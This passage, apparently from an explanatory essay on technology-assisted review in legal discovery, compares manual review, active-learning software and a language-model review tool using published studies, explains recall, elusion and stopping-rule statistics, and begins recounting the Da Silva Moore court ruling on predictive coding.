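| Financial forecasts | 4,369 | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 20,000 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
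| Football and gambling | 34,446 | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 15,521 | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

On average, people working with TAR read 1.9% of the collection. The Waterloo team spent a total of 118 hours on its four requests. Reading the whole collection once at 50 documents an hour would have taken more than 16,000 hours.

The result is stronger for precision than for recall, because chance could explain the 17-point gap in average recall but not the 53-point gap in precision. Recall did not differ significantly on three of the five requests. The manual reviewers had poor recall only on the requests about financial forecasts and the destruction of documents.

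Grossman and Cormack also looked at what the human reviewers had missed. They examined 211 documents about document destruction or football that the reviewers had rejected but that one of the two teams had found and the topic authority had accepted. They classed 65% of these as plain errors, including an email that included the line "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". Another 31% depended on how the authority had interpreted the request, such as its decision that automatic warnings about a full mailbox counted as documents about destroying documents. The remaining 4% were debatable even with the authority's guidelines. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Grossman and Cormack did the classifying themselves.

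### Two teams out of eleven

Grossman and Cormack had a stake in the outcome. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry, and both helped coordinate TREC's legal searches. They disclosed that they had picked Waterloo and H5 as the teams most likely to show that TAR could beat manual review, already knowing that these teams had the best results on their requests. To allow for this, they multiplied their p-values by eleven, the number of teams, and the precision result remained highly significant.

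That correction makes luck an unlikely explanation for the two teams' success, but it doesn't show that other teams would have done as well, and they mostly didn't. Keeling and colleagues list the results of all 24 entries, which averaged 41.4% recall and 51.3% precision. Those averages are a little unfair to the software because they include two extra requests, one of which had an unreliable answer key. But on the same five requests that Grossman and Cormack used, the other teams' 12 entries still averaged only about 38% recall and 44% precision. The manual reviewers averaged 59% recall on those requests, considerably more than a typical team with software.

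The appeals are harder to assess. Each team could spend up to ten hours asking the topic authority what a request meant, and the same person later decided that team's appeals. The reviewers took no part in the appeals. The authority could tell that accepting a document would help a team and hurt the reviewers, and teams won about 90% of their appeals on average. One of the two chosen teams appealed more than half of the judgments it disagreed with, and the other appealed 97.5%, compared with an average of 31.8%.

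TREC's sampling magnified the effect. It had sampled lightly from the documents that no team had picked, so each sampled document stood for many others, and a successful appeal about one could count up to 150 times as much as an appeal about another document. According to Keeling and colleagues, the information scientist William Webber found that the law students' precision on one request rose from 5% to 41% if he scored the sample without scaling it up to the whole collection. The 5% figure therefore depends heavily on a few judgments with large weights, though 41% is not necessarily the right figure, since documents outside the teams' selections make up most of a collection.

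Grossman and Cormack point to features of the test that helped the manual reviewers. Any mistake that no team appealed stayed in the answer key as correct. The reviewers also had detailed written guidelines, whereas the teams had to work out which transactions a request covered. The reviewers' sample contained a higher share of responsive documents than the full collection, which probably made it less tedious to read.

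The results do not support Keeling and colleagues' further argument that law students are a poor substitute for experienced lawyers. Students reviewed the two transaction requests and found 76% and 80% of the responsive documents, while the professional companies found 25%, 37% and 79% on the requests they reviewed. The missed documents that Grossman and Cormack examined were also the professionals' mistakes. Better supervision might have improved the reviews. When Webber removed the reviewers who marked an unusual share of documents responsive and gave their work to the others, results generally improved on every request but one.

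The 2011 study shows that skilled people with good software can beat a manual review while reading a small part of the collection. It doesn't show that a party will get this result just by buying TAR software. It also didn't test software alone, since Waterloo's people screened every document the team submitted. Keeling and colleagues consider this the main problem with how lawyers use the study, because some of the precision that readers credit to the machine must have come from the people who removed its mistakes.

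### The filter that Keeling tested

Keeling and colleagues tried to measure what that human screening adds. At the time, Robert Keeling was a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, and the other three ran discovery at AT&T or sold data-analysis services at the consultancy Ankura. They used predictive coding in almost all their cases, but they wrote as advisers to producing parties, who reduce a risk each time they hold back an unresponsive document.

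The test in the 2020 article used a real case, Project A, with more than 10 million documents. Predictive coding selected the documents that scored above a cut-off chosen to give 75% recall, and reviewers then read them. In a sample of 1,602, the reviewers accepted 1,384 and rejected 218. Subject experts judged the same sample without seeing those decisions and found that 57 of the 218 rejected documents were responsive. The article reported that human review raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by 2.67 percentage points.

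These figures were wrong. The article's table left out the experts' verdicts on the 1,384 accepted documents, and without those nobody can calculate precision. The figure of 96.4% matches the share of the reviewers' decisions that would have been correct if they had made no mistakes at all among the documents they accepted:

(1,384 + 161) ÷ 1,602 = 96.4%

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, noticed the mistake and estimated the missing numbers from others in the article. They estimated that precision after human review was about 89% and recall was 71.69%. They called it unremarkable that human screening would raise precision and lower recall, and noted that the test did not evaluate exhaustive manual review because both sides of the comparison were forms of TAR. They too had a commercial interest by then, since Grossman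 ran a discovery law and consulting firm and the pair had registered Continuous Active Learning as a trademark.

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, admitted the error and published the missing counts:

| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Reviewers rejected | 57 | 161 | 218 |
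| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

Human review therefore raised precision from 77.84% to 85.98% and lowered recall from 75% to 71.57%. F1 rose slightly, from 0.764 to 0.782. The reviewers caught fewer than half of the software's 355 mistakes, and about a quarter of the documents they rejected were responsive.

Keeling and colleagues described the loss of 3.43 points of recall as small. They also estimated that the case contained about 3.4 million responsive documents, so the loss amounts to roughly 118,000 of them. The producing party benefits by keeping back hundreds of thousands of unresponsive documents, but the requesting party never sees those 118,000 responsive documents.

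The rejoinder also estimates recall for the whole production at 92.7%, largely because the party also had to hand over low-scoring emails and attachments that belonged with high-scoring ones. The calculation appears to count as missed only the responsive documents left below the cut-off, not those that the reviewers rejected by mistake. Including those 118,000 documents would lower recall to about 89%, which is still high.

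Keeling and colleagues also argue that finding the most important documents takes human judgment because software cannot do it reliably. Their evidence is that 425 of the 1,015 documents lawyers used as deposition exhibits in Project A had scored below 90 out of 100. But the classifier had been trained to recognise responsive documents, not important ones. Even so, 58% of the exhibits were among the very few documents in the collection that scored above 90, so the scores were quite useful for finding important documents too. The article gives no figure for how well first-level human reviewers would have picked out the same exhibits.

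### The Redgrave trial

Keeling later became co-managing partner of Redgrave, a law firm that advises on discovery, and led its 2026 trial comparing a language model with a human team. The trial used 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not just discuss selling opioids.

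On one side, 24 reviewers read 34,409 documents in an order set by Relativity's active-learning program. Later they read the other 10,595 as well, so that the researchers had a human decision on every document. On the other side, one lawyer wrote instructions for aiR for Review, Relativity's language-model tool, and the tool judged all 45,004. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 without seeing either side's decisions and marked 73 responsive. Cormack and Grossman give the results with their 95% intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the sample:

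| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) |
| Reviewers with active learning | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |

The language model found 64 of the 73 documents the expert judged responsive, and the human team found 47. The intervals for recall do not overlap, so an unlucky sample probably doesn't explain the difference. Keeling also reports elusion of 1% for the language model and 3% for the team. The model needed a small fraction of the lawyers' hours, but more than 70% of the documents it selected were unresponsive by the expert's standard.

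Keeling blames the low precision of both methods partly on the collection's richness, which was about 7% when the trial's designers had aimed for 20% to 25%. Cormack and Grossman reply that this explanation implies both methods should do worse on the full archive of 1.4 million documents if its richness is even lower.

After the blind review, the researchers showed the expert the language model's reasons and quotations for 151 documents that the model had picked and the expert had rejected. The expert changed ten of them to responsive and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. If all ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Cameron objects that no second expert checked whether the model had corrected the first one or just persuaded him. The researchers also never showed the expert arguments against the 73 documents he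 had accepted, so the process could only add responsive documents to the key, and only ones the model had found.

Several commercial interests surrounded the trial. Relativity makes both tools and published Keeling's account on its own blog under a title calling the study independent. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* uses the trial to advertise a 98% reduction in review hours. In *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), the review company Cimplifi, which supported the trial, calls itself a neutral participant but also recommends the language-model tool as a defensible alternative. To Redgrave's credit, it gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who were likely to be critical.

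### Adding and removing the human filter

Cormack and Grossman object that the two headline figures measure different jobs. On the human side, a document counted as found only if the active-learning program ranked it high enough and a reviewer then accepted it. On the language model's side, the model's own choice was enough. They call the two arrangements filtered and unfiltered review, and they calculated recall for both tools under each:

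| | Unfiltered: the software decides | Filtered: a reviewer must also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 87.7% | 59.5% |
| Active learning | 97.2% | 64.4% |

Redgrave put the language model 23 points ahead by comparing the top-left figure with the bottom-right one, but active learning is ahead within each column.

The reason is that the reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert had marked responsive. Once they had the final say, no software could have achieved more than about 66% recall, even with a perfect ranking. The active-learning program put about 71 of the expert's 73 documents in front of the reviewers, who then rejected 24 of them, so the ranking accounted for only about two of the 26 missing documents. When Cormack and Grossman passed the language model's choices through the same reviewers, the reviewers again rejected documents the expert had marked responsive.

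However, to reach the 97.2% for unfiltered active learning, a party would have to hand over all 34,409 documents that the program put up for review, which is 76% of the collection. At a richness of 7.3%, only about 9% of those would be responsive. The language model reached 87.7% by selecting about 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that an unfiltered production from the active-learning program would probably be disproportionate, and that the language model can beat the program at some points along the ranking. In the filtered column, the five-point lead amounts to about four of the 73 documents, well within sampling error.

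S-CAL is a fairer comparison for the language model because it can also classify unread documents. Trained on 2,000 labels, none from the expert's sample, it closely matched the language model's results. Cormack and Grossman also found that CAL did better than either of Relativity's tools in filtered review at every point. They invented both methods and ran them after the trial, on data whose answers already existed. But the software derives from a version they made public years ago, which limits how far they could have tailored it to this case.

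Overlap offers another way to compare the methods, since it penalises both missed documents and wrong selections:

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Language model, including borderline documents and errors | 0.275 |
| Human reviewers | 0.322 |
| S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Language model, relevant and highly relevant only | 0.421 |

The version in the top row, which achieved 88% recall, agreed with the expert less than the human reviewers did. With the stricter setting, the language model had the highest agreement with the expert. The reviewers' agreement score of 0.322 is near the top of the published range for pairs of professionals, so they were not an unusually bad team.

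S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than did the reviewers who had trained it. This may be because a classifier learns patterns from all its labels together, which can smooth out some of the random inconsistencies among the 24 reviewers, though not a misunderstanding they all share. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so the difference could also be chance.

Redgrave's comparison is still useful to a party choosing between two services as firms sell them. A managed review normally includes human reviewers, so the responsive documents they wrongly reject affect both the client and the requesting party. The comparison doesn't show that language models recognise responsive documents better than older software, because most of the difference came from the human reviewers. Their error rate also varies widely between projects. Project A's reviewers rejected under 5% of the responsive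 documents they saw, compared with about a third in the Redgrave trial, where the legal test was difficult and responsive documents were rare.

Even this may be unfair to the reviewers. The key contains one expert's reading of a difficult standard, and the lawyer who wrote the model's instructions may simply have read it more as the expert did. Cormack and Grossman raise this possibility but could not test it because Redgrave keeps its instructions confidential. The opioid cases were also heavily publicised, so a language model may know more about them than it would about an ordinary commercial dispute.

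### A second test of the same tool

In a 2026 law-journal article, Keeling and colleagues tested aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter. An early version of the article reported 89% recall and 85% precision, but the final figures were 83.9% and 84.7%. Precision was roughly three times as high as in the Redgrave trial of the same product, while recall was similar.

The researchers measured the tool against the decisions of human reviewers, which they treated as correct by definition. The result can therefore show how well the tool imitates a human review, but not that it is better than one. The client and a discovery vendor also helped to choose the sample.

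Recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7% correspond to an overlap of about 0.73, as high as the archivist's agreement with their own earlier judgments. However, high overlap is easier to reach when a larger share of the sample is responsive. Two people who each mark a random half of a set will have an overlap of about 33%, compared with under 4% if they each mark a random 7%. To predict how the tool will perform on its own documents, a party therefore needs to know what share of them is responsive and how clear the request is, and should be wary of relying on a recall figure from another case.

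## Deciding when to stop and measuring what was missed

A party has to decide when to end its search and then work out how much the search missed. Both are difficult because nobody knows how many responsive documents the collection holds.

A party might have a collection of 1,000,000 documents. Software ranks them, and people read the top 50,000 and find 40,000 responsive. The party then wants to know whether it can leave the other 950,000 unread.

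### Stopping when new finds become rare

The simplest rule is to stop when responsive documents rarely turn up. Suppose only 50 of the last 1,000 documents read were responsive. If reviewers read 50 documents an hour, they spent an average of 24 minutes finding each responsive one, and the next ones will probably take longer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes this as the typical way to end a continuous active learning (CAL) review. Three of the five authors work at Relativity. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) adds the condition that the few responsive documents still turning up should be neither important nor of a new kind.

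This heuristic does not guarantee any level of recall. Reviewers may be finding few responsive documents because few remain, or because the classifier gives the remaining ones low scores. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore suggest sampling low-ranked documents during the review. Even if only 1% of the 950,000 unread documents are responsive, the search has missed 9,500.

Researchers have automated the rule by plotting responsive documents found against documents read. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, and a "knee" rule stops the review once the slope has dropped far enough below its starting value. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tests knee rules and some alternatives on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. AutoTAR ranked the studies for each question. The target rule in the table stops the review once it has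 found every document in a small random set of relevant ones.

| Stopping rule | Average recall | Average share left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Knee, set to stop early | 90.9% | 74.7% |
| Knee, set to stop late | 100% | 7.9% |
| S-CAL, set to stop early | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| S-CAL, set to stop late | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| Target, 3 documents | 99.9% | 48.6% |
| Target, 5 documents | 99.9% | 33.2% |

Changing one setting of the knee rule raised the share of documents reviewed from a quarter to 92%. S-CAL overshot its 70% recall target by 28 points. These figures show how much a heuristic can depend on its settings, but they may not carry over to a lawsuit with 40,000 responsive emails, because medical questions can have very few relevant studies.

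### Sampling what the search left behind

To find out what is in the unread pile, the party draws a random sample of 1,500 documents from it and has someone judge them. Suppose 15 are responsive:

Elusion = 15 ÷ 1,500 = 1%

Missed documents = 1% × 950,000 = 9,500

Recall = 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 9,500) = 81%

A different random sample might have contained 10 responsive documents, or 20. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%. If the true figure were 1.64%, only one sample in 40 would contain 15 or fewer responsive documents, and if it were 0.56%, only one in 40 would contain 15 or more. Those limits correspond to about 15,600 and 5,300 missed documents, so recall is between roughly 72% and 88%.

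This calculation treats the 40,000 as exact. If the party had estimated it from a sample of 400 of the 50,000 documents, the count could be off by about 2,000 either way. That would move recall by only about one percentage point, and nearly all the uncertainty would still come from the unread pile.

Reading the 50,000 selected documents more carefully would not show how many responsive documents the search missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from inside the selected set cannot put any useful limit on that number. Suppose two collections have identical selected documents, but in the second collection every document left behind is responsive. Someone who looks only at labels from the selected documents cannot tell the two collections apart, so any limit they state must allow for the possibility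 that every unselected document is responsive.

Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample can also mislead by finding nothing. If the party had sampled only 150 of the unread documents, it would have had a 22% chance of finding no responsive ones and so estimating recall at 100%. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the "rule of three" for such samples. If a sample of n documents contains no responsive ones, the party can be 95% confident that elusion is below about 3 ÷ n. For 150 documents that limit is 2%, which allows for as many as 19,000 missed documents and recall as low as 68%.

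### Why an elusion cap does not guarantee recall

An elusion figure of 1% sounds like 99% recall, but elusion is a share of the documents left behind, not of the responsive ones. The same elusion can therefore go with very different levels of recall, depending on how many responsive documents the search found:

| Elusion in the 950,000 | Missed | Recall if the search found 40,000 | Recall if it found 5,000 |
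|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 89% | 51% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 81% | 34% |
| 3% | 28,500 | 58% | 15% |

A party could keep a promise to hold elusion at or below 3% and still miss 85% of the responsive documents. In an extreme case given by Grossman and Cormack, 1% of a collection is responsive and a review marks every document unresponsive. Elusion is then 1%, though the review has found none of the responsive documents.

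A cap on elusion is most misleading when responsive documents are rare, because elusion is then low even if the search is poor. To calculate recall from elusion, the requesting party also needs the number of unread documents and the number of responsive documents found. The same person should judge samples from both sides of the cut-off, because someone with a stricter standard for responsiveness would find fewer missed documents among the unread ones.

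### How many documents to sample

A party can also estimate recall directly. It draws a random sample from the whole collection, has an expert pick out the responsive documents, and counts how many of those the search had found. For a margin of 5 points either way at 95% confidence, the usual formula gives:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = about 385

Ahmadia and colleagues point out that 385 is the number of responsive documents the sample must contain, though people often take it for the size of the whole sample. At a richness of 1%, a party would have to read about 38,500 random documents to find 385 responsive ones, which would take 770 hours at 50 documents an hour. In the million-document example, where nearly 5% are responsive, it would have to read about 7,800. The formula assumes the worst case, recall of 50%. If recall is 80%, about 246 responsive documents are enough.

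If the party can sample only 1,500 documents, its choice of design makes little difference. A sample of that size from the whole million would contain about 74 responsive documents, of which the search would have found about 60. That gives an interval of roughly 70% to 89%, almost the same as before, because both samples contain about 15 missed documents.

Another popular sample size is 2,400, which supposedly gives a margin of error of 2 points. Grossman and Cormack call this a fallacy. The margin is 2% of the whole set being sampled, so an estimate of 9,500 responsive documents in the unread pile would have a margin of 19,000 either way. An exact calculation gives a narrower range. If 24 of the 2,400 sampled documents were responsive, it would put recall between about 74% and 87%. Even so, sampling 900 more documents narrows the original interval by only about three points.

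Low richness makes all of this harder. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 500,000 documents holds about 10,000 responsive ones. The party samples 1,500 of the 491,500 it left behind and finds 10, so elusion is 0.67%. The researchers estimate recall at 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is wider, because they treat the 10,000 as known when it came from an earlier sample.

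### Why checking until the search passes biases the result

A party may be tempted to check these estimates now and then and stop the review once estimated recall reaches a target, such as 80%.

In what e-discovery practitioners call the countdown method, the team estimates the number of responsive documents at the start and stops after finding a set share of them. Suppose a random sample of 1,500 from the million documents contains 74 responsive ones. That suggests a total of about 49,300, so a team aiming for 80% would stop at about 39,500. But the sample is consistent with any total from roughly 39,000 to 62,000, so when reviewers have found 40,000, recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 100%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call the method seriously flawed. If the estimate is too high, the team may read the whole collection without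 reaching its target.

A team can set aside a random sample of responsive documents before the review, track how many of them the reviewers find, and stop as soon as they have found 80%. Lewis and colleagues report that this rule is widely used and show that it makes teams stop too early on average.

Suppose the sample has 10 responsive documents, so the review ends when it reaches the eighth. Line up all the responsive documents in the order in which the review would find them. The 10 sampled ones divide that line into 11 stretches of equal average length. The eighth is therefore, on average, 8/11 of the way along, so expected recall is 73% and not 80%. With 100 sampled documents it is 80/101, or 79%. Lewis and colleagues prove this for a 50% target in a collection of N documents that are all relevant, with a sample of n:

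Expected recall = ½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

The result is below 50% unless the sample is the entire collection. The bias arises because the team stops the first time its estimate looks good enough, which sometimes happens by chance.

Repeated elusion tests have the same problem, and it can be much worse. A team reads until it rarely finds responsive documents, then samples the unread pile and stops if the estimated recall is high enough. If not, it adds the sample to the training data, reads more and tests again. Suppose the team has found 40,000 responsive documents, true recall is 75%, the target is 80% and each test samples 1,500 unread documents. The search passes if the sample contains 15 or fewer responsive documents. At 75% recall, the sample should contain about 21, but the search will still pass by luck about 11% of the time. If the reading between tests finds almost nothing, the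 search has more than a 40% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari insist that each new round needs fresh labels. A team that learns only that its search failed has still learned something from the sample, so it can't use that sample to certify a search it changed in response. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly warn that a sample examined during training may no longer be a neutral test of the finished review.

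Even with a fresh sample each time, repeated testing gives an inadequate search more chances to pass. To control that risk, the party has to limit the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. If each of five tests has at most a 1% chance of passing an inadequate search, the chance that at least one of them passes it is at most 5%. Ahmadia and colleagues sensibly advise validating again after fixing a problem, but if a party repeats an ordinary test until it passes, the final pass is weak evidence that the search was adequate.

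### Stopping rules with a valid guarantee

Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids the bias by making the team go a little further. It works for any order of review:

1. Choose a recall target and a confidence level, such as 80% and 95%.
2. Draw random documents until the sample contains r responsive ones, judged by people outside the review team.
3. Calculate j, the number of these that the team must find.
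4. Stop when the team reaches the jth one.

If recall is t, the probability that the team has found exactly k of the r sampled documents is:

C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k)

Here C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. The required j is the smallest number for which these probabilities, summed from k = 0 to k = j − 1, reach 95%. A review with only 80% recall would then have at most a 5% chance of having found j or more. For a sample of 14, the team must find all 14, which would happen with probability 0.8^14, or 4.4%, at 80% recall. A sample of 13 is too small, because the chance of finding all 13 would be 5.5%.

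The first two columns below come from Lewis and colleagues. The others apply the rule to the million-document example.

| Responsive documents in sample | Team must find | Random documents to read first | Average recall at stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 280 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 610 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 1,010 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 3,190 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 9,230 | 83% |

Every row gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. A bigger sample costs more at the start but lets the team stop sooner. Raising recall from 85% to 93% means finding about 4,000 more responsive documents, which are the hardest to find. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of a standard text collection on nine topics. On one hard topic, the unluckiest sample of 14 kept the review going until round 759 of 805. On another, the worst case with a sample of 14 cost 14 times as much as the worst case with a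 sample of 30.

Going over the target can be unwelcome for reasons other than cost. A litigant who would prefer to hand over nothing, but must hand over 80% of the relevant documents, does not want its supplier to deliver 90%. A precise stopping rule therefore saves the producing party money and limits what the other side gets. The requesting party would do better with a small sample, because it makes the stopping rule less precise and the review more likely to exceed the target.

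An older version, Cormack and Grossman's Target rule, uses 10 random responsive documents and stops when the review has found them all. It is designed to achieve 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues confirm that it does, and calculate that nine documents would have been enough. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) extends the proof to other recall targets and confidence levels. The rule's weakness is that if the person judging the sample marks even one irrelevant document responsive, the team may have to read most of the collection to reach it.

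Rules like these are the best choice when a party needs a statistical guarantee, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), but the sampling makes them prohibitively expensive in many settings. If 0.6% of the documents in a collection are responsive, finding 158 of them would take a random sample of more than 26,000. S-CAL uses the same labels to train the classifier, estimate recall and complete part of the review, but a team can use it only if its software selects documents the way S-CAL requires.

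### Who judges the sample

All these calculations assume that the labels on the sample are right. If they are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, as when the Redgrave team's own check suggested perfect recall. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so even a very large sample judged by the same team could have produced a narrow interval around the wrong number.

Grossman and Cormack's solution is to sample every pile and have one expert judge the sampled documents together, in random order, without knowing which pile each came from. Their protocol, adapted from a court order described in a later section, samples 400 documents that reviewers marked responsive, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software left unread. If the party first culled the collection with search terms, the protocol adds 1,600 of the culled documents.

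In the million-document example, reviewers accepted 40,000 documents and rejected 10,000. Suppose the expert accepts 340 of the first 400, 60 of the second 400 and 16 of the 1,600:

| Pile | Documents | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 40,000 | 340 of 400 | 34,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 10,000 | 60 of 400 | 1,500 |
| Unread | 950,000 | 16 of 1,600 | 9,500 |

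Recall is now 34,000 ÷ 45,000, or 76%, though elusion in the unread pile is still 1%. The earlier figure of 81% treated all 40,000 documents the reviewers had marked responsive as correct and left out the responsive documents they had rejected.

Ahmadia and colleagues also want the first judgment to be blind. They then recommend a second pass, in which the judges see where they disagreed with the review and may change their minds. This will catch some of the judges' mistakes, but it may also pull them towards the review they are testing, which would raise the recall estimate. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging the changes, which would let a party report recall both before and after the second pass, and the requesting party should ask for both figures.

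Blind, independent judging can also assess the software more fairly. S-CAL agreed with the Redgrave expert more closely than the reviewers who trained it did. Cormack and Grossman describe this as consistent with *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, a 2024 paper they wrote with three colleagues. If this pattern is common, a party that scores its classifier against the trainers' labels will count some of the classifier's correct decisions as mistakes.

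### Twenty decisive documents

Recall counts a memo that decides the case the same as another copy of a meeting reminder. Suppose 20 of the million documents really matter. If the search missed all 20, recall would still be 81%, and finding them would have raised it by only 0.04 percentage points.

A random sample is unlikely to reveal the loss. The chance that 3,000 documents drawn from the million include at least one of the 20 is:

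1 − (1 − 0.003)^20 = about 6%

If all 20 are in the unread pile, the sample of 1,500 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the party would have to read about 132,000 of the 950,000 unread documents.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit able to rule out m missed documents among N unread ones must label a number of them roughly proportional to N ÷ m, even if it uses the earlier labels to choose each new document. The proof covers audits that have to work wherever the missed documents are. A party willing to guess where they are can label far fewer.

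That is what Grossman and Cormack recommend. They estimate that perhaps 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical search resemble one another and may be only marginally important, while a few unusual ones matter a great deal. They consider a review deficient at any level of recall if it systematically misses the unusual ones. They suggest running varied keyword searches on the unread documents, much as an auditor examines the accounts where errors are most likely, and checking whether any missed document in the sample is important or new. Neither step produces a percentage, but both have a better chance than a random sample of finding the 20.

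In some fields low recall does little harm. Fletcher and Stevenson tested a rule that stops the review once the evidence clearly places a medical test above or below a chosen standard. For false positive rates, only 31% of the relevant studies had been found on average at that point, but the conclusion matched that of the full evidence on 97% of the questions. Medical studies of the same test mostly estimate the same quantity, so a few good ones can stand in for the rest. Low recall is riskier when the search could miss a decisive memo, because other documents can't replace it.

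### What recall to aim for

There is no official recall target. Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete at 75% or 80% recall, because the right level depends on what is at stake and how much more searching would cost. They recommend writing down the measures, the sampling plan and the conditions for further work before the review begins.

Grossman and Cormack's rule of thumb is that an estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. The range reflects how often reviewers disagree. Grossman and Cormack read the research as showing that two competent reviewers will each accept at most about 70% of the documents the other marked responsive. They complain that lawyers have turned this observation into a pass mark without asking what the 70% measures.

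The meaning of a recall figure depends heavily on which steps it covers. If search terms, software and reviewers each keep 85% of the responsive documents that reach them, the whole process finds only 61% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), yet a party could truthfully report 85% for any one step. Grossman and Cormack's range applies to the whole process as judged by a blind expert, so a party that measures only its software needs a considerably higher figure.

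Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, trace recall targets to litigation, where one side owes documents to the other, and propose a different rule for searches that inform a decision. The searcher keeps reading only while:

chance that the next document is decisive × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the next document reveals the truth, and knowing the truth is worth $50,000. Reading that document is then worth up to $5, so a searcher who pays $2 to read it should continue. This rule suits a patent examiner, who needs only one earlier invention to reject an application. It suits legal discovery less well, because a party producing documents would hardly search at all if it applied the rule to its own interests. A judge would therefore have to set the value of knowing the truth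 on behalf of both sides.

Ahmadia and colleagues also suggest that parties avoid committing to a numerical target before the review, or leave room to change it for good cause. Some flexibility is reasonable because nobody knows in advance how hard a collection will be to search. But the producing party sees the results first and can always argue that more work would cost too much. The requesting party is in a stronger position if both sides agree at the start on the sampling method and who will judge the sample, even if they leave the target open.

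## What courts have allowed and what they make parties disclose

American courts have let producing parties use TAR since 2012 and have generally refused to force it on parties that prefer another method. They agree much less about what a party must disclose when it uses TAR.

### Da Silva Moore and its training plan

In 2011, five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, alleging discrimination against women in pay and promotion. MSL had agreed to search the files of certain employees, which included about three million emails, and wanted to use predictive coding on the emails. The plaintiffs accepted the software but objected to how MSL planned to use it.

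The dispute went to Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial matters such as discovery. Peck already favoured the technology. In an October 2011 article, he had observed that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a court to approve it before trying it. Peck (2012) gave that approval in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*.

MSL had first proposed to train the software and then review and hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, which would cost $200,000 at $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke". Nobody could know before the training how many important documents would rank below the 40,000th, so he refused to fix the number in advance. The plan he accepted worked like this:

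1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection.
2. They add documents from keyword and other targeted searches, including 4,000 from searches that use the plaintiffs' own keywords.
3. The software learns from the labels and suggests more relevant documents. The lawyers label at least 500 of these, and the software learns again.
4. They run up to seven such rounds. They may stop early if a round changes the predicted number of relevant documents by less than 5% and finds no new highly relevant ones.
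5. They label a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software has rejected.
6. They read everything the software predicts to be relevant, and produce what is relevant and not privileged.

MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every document its lawyers labelled in the first five steps, relevant or not, unless it was privileged. With all seven rounds, that would come to about 12,300 documents, plus those from MSL's own searches. If the plaintiffs disagreed with a label, the two sides would discuss it and ask Peck to decide if they couldn't agree. The plaintiffs had to return the irrelevant documents afterwards.

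Peck gave five reasons for allowing the software: the parties had agreed to it, there were more than three million emails, the software was better than the alternatives, it would keep the cost in proportion to the case, and MSL's process was transparent. The agreement was limited, because the plaintiffs had written into the plan that they objected to all of it.

The claim that the software was better was based partly on Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study. Peck took the research to show that computerised searches are at least as accurate as manual review, although that study had tested only two strong teams out of eleven. But nobody was seriously proposing to read every email, which would have taken 60,000 hours at 50 emails an hour. The realistic alternative was keyword search, and the word "training" alone matched 165,208 emails.

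### The plaintiffs' objections

The plaintiffs asked the district judge, who can review a magistrate judge's orders, to overturn the plan. They argued that it would excuse MSL's lawyers from certifying that its production was "complete." Rule 26(g) does not require that certification for responses to document requests.

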